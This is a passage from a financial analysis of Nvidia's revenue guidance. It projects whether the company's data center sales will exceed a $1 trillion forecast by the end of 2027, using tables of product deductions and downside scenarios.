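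By contrast, the cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt against default for a year fell by roughly $20,000 in the week to November 18, to about $121,000. Traders thought Nvidia might borrow less without Huang.

After his return, S&P, which rates Nvidia AA, warned that it might downgrade the company because the episode had exposed weaknesses in the board's oversight, according to Slashdot's *S&P Warns Nvidia's Board May Be Compromised* (2026). A downgrade could affect sales indirectly, because lenders value Nvidia's guarantees for AI clouds and AI labs only as highly as Nvidia's own credit. A one-step cut from AA would probably make little difference.

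Kress repeated the 75% forecast on December 1, so Nvidia has now kept it under both chief executives. The company's full quarterly report was late, but she said it was nearly complete, EconoTimes reported.

### From guidance to a three-year total

Nvidia's revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion. With the $130 billion it expects in the fourth, the year's total would be about $424 billion. If revenue then grows 75%, it would reach about $741 billion in fiscal 2028. Including the $216 billion from fiscal 2026, the three-year total would be about $1.38 trillion.

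This total depends on three inputs:

- Nvidia gave a range of 3% either way for the January quarter. Because the growth rate multiplies the result, the range moves the three-year total by about $11 billion in each direction.
- Each percentage point of growth in fiscal 2028 is worth about $4.2 billion.
- Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks and fiscal 2028 has 52. Revenue per week must therefore grow by about 78% to give 75% for the year.

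The growth rate is the least certain input. To reach $741 billion, revenue would have to grow about 18% every quarter through fiscal 2028, starting from the weekly rate Nvidia expects for the January quarter. Revenue has recently grown at least that fast, but Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter implies growth of only about 4% after adjusting for the extra week. Either that forecast is cautious, as Nvidia's record suggests, or growth has to speed up again in 2027, when Nvidia expects more supply and higher prices.

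The $1.38 trillion is also not comparable with the March forecast, which covers fewer products and follows the calendar year. The table converts the $1.38 trillion to the forecast's basis. It assumes that revenue outside the data center grows 40% in fiscal 2028, close to its latest rate, and that data center revenue rises by the same percentage each quarter.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's total revenue, fiscal 2026 to 2028 | $1,381 billion |
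| Gaming, cars and other products outside the data center | −$94 billion |
| Data center revenue in January 2028 | −$73 billion |
| Blackwell sales from January 1 to 26, 2025 | +$3 billion |
| Hopper sales that Nvidia has disclosed | −$10 billion |
| Vera processors sold on their own | −$60 billion |
| Rubin Ultra and Groq-based racks | −$33 billion |
| Sales that count toward the $1 trillion | $1,114 billion |

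The deduction for January 2028 is large because that month ends a year in which sales would have nearly doubled. The $60 billion for Vera is the nearly $20 billion that Nvidia expected in 2026 plus at least twice as much in fiscal 2028, when it expects its total CPU revenue to more than double. If some of that revenue comes from processors inside Vera Rubin systems, the deduction for Vera is too large.

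The $33 billion is a guess that assumes Rubin Ultra and the Groq-based racks will make up 10% of data center revenue from August to December 2027. Nvidia has not published a forecast for either.

On these assumptions, Nvidia would beat the March forecast by about 11%. Data center revenue through December 2027 would be about $1.21 trillion before the deductions for particular products. That fits Stacy Rasgon's August estimate of about $200 billion above the $1 trillion forecast.

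The result also depends on the forecast including networking, as the evidence suggests it does. If networking were excluded, the same projection would fall by about another $235 billion, to about $880 billion.

### If growth stops or sales fall

The guidance could be wrong, so the table tests the March forecast against weaker sales. "Flat" means weekly data center revenue stays at the rate implied for the January 2027 quarter. The 30% fall happens at the start of August 2027 and lasts for the rest of the year. In the cases without growth, standalone Vera brings in $20 billion a year instead of doubling.

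| Case | Data center revenue to the end of 2027 | Sales that count toward the $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia meets its guidance | $1.21 trillion | $1.11 trillion |
| Sales grow as guided, then fall 30% | $1.06 trillion | $980 billion |
| Sales are flat | $1.00 trillion | $940 billion |
| Sales are flat, then fall 30% | $950 billion | $890 billion |

If weekly sales stayed flat, data center revenue would exceed $1 trillion by about $2 billion, which is far less than the error in the estimate. Revenue would reach $1.03 trillion if every later 13-week quarter matched the 14-week quarter's total, but weekly sales would have to grow by nearly 8% for that to happen.

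If sales fell 30% late in 2027, total data center revenue would still pass $1 trillion by the end of the year, because sales would have grown so much by then. On the guided path, data center revenue would be about $158 billion in the quarter ending around August 1, 2027. A 30% drop would cut that to about $111 billion a quarter, slightly more than in the quarter ending in October 2026. For the total to end the year below $1 trillion, quarterly revenue would have to fall by more than half, to about its level in the spring of 2026.

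On the stricter count, sales fall short of the forecast in all three weaker cases, by 2% to 11%, and on the guided path a drop of about 20% in August would be enough to miss. But nobody outside Nvidia could establish such a shortfall from its published accounts, since they do not separate the products. If data center revenue came to $1.0 trillion, Nvidia and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether it had met the forecast.

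These cases describe what would happen, not how likely it is. Sales have not fallen in any of the seven quarters since January 2025. In November AlphaSense put the cloud industry's backlog of signed contracts at $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. Kress said on December 1 that she had seen no data showing that hyperscalers' AI spending would peak in 2027 or 2028, according to 新浪网's *英伟达CFO：没有证据表明AI开支正在见顶* (2026). She has an obvious interest in saying so, and plans for 2028 can still change. But the systems take so long to build that orders for much of 2027 must already be in place, so Nvidia knows more about 2027 than about 2028.

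On the guided path, data center revenue would pass $1 trillion around the end of September 2027. Under the stricter count, the total would reach that mark in early November, less than two months before the forecast period ends. If problems with memory, power or customers' financing delayed Nvidia's growth by a quarter, the last of those sales could therefore slip into 2028 even if no customer canceled an order.
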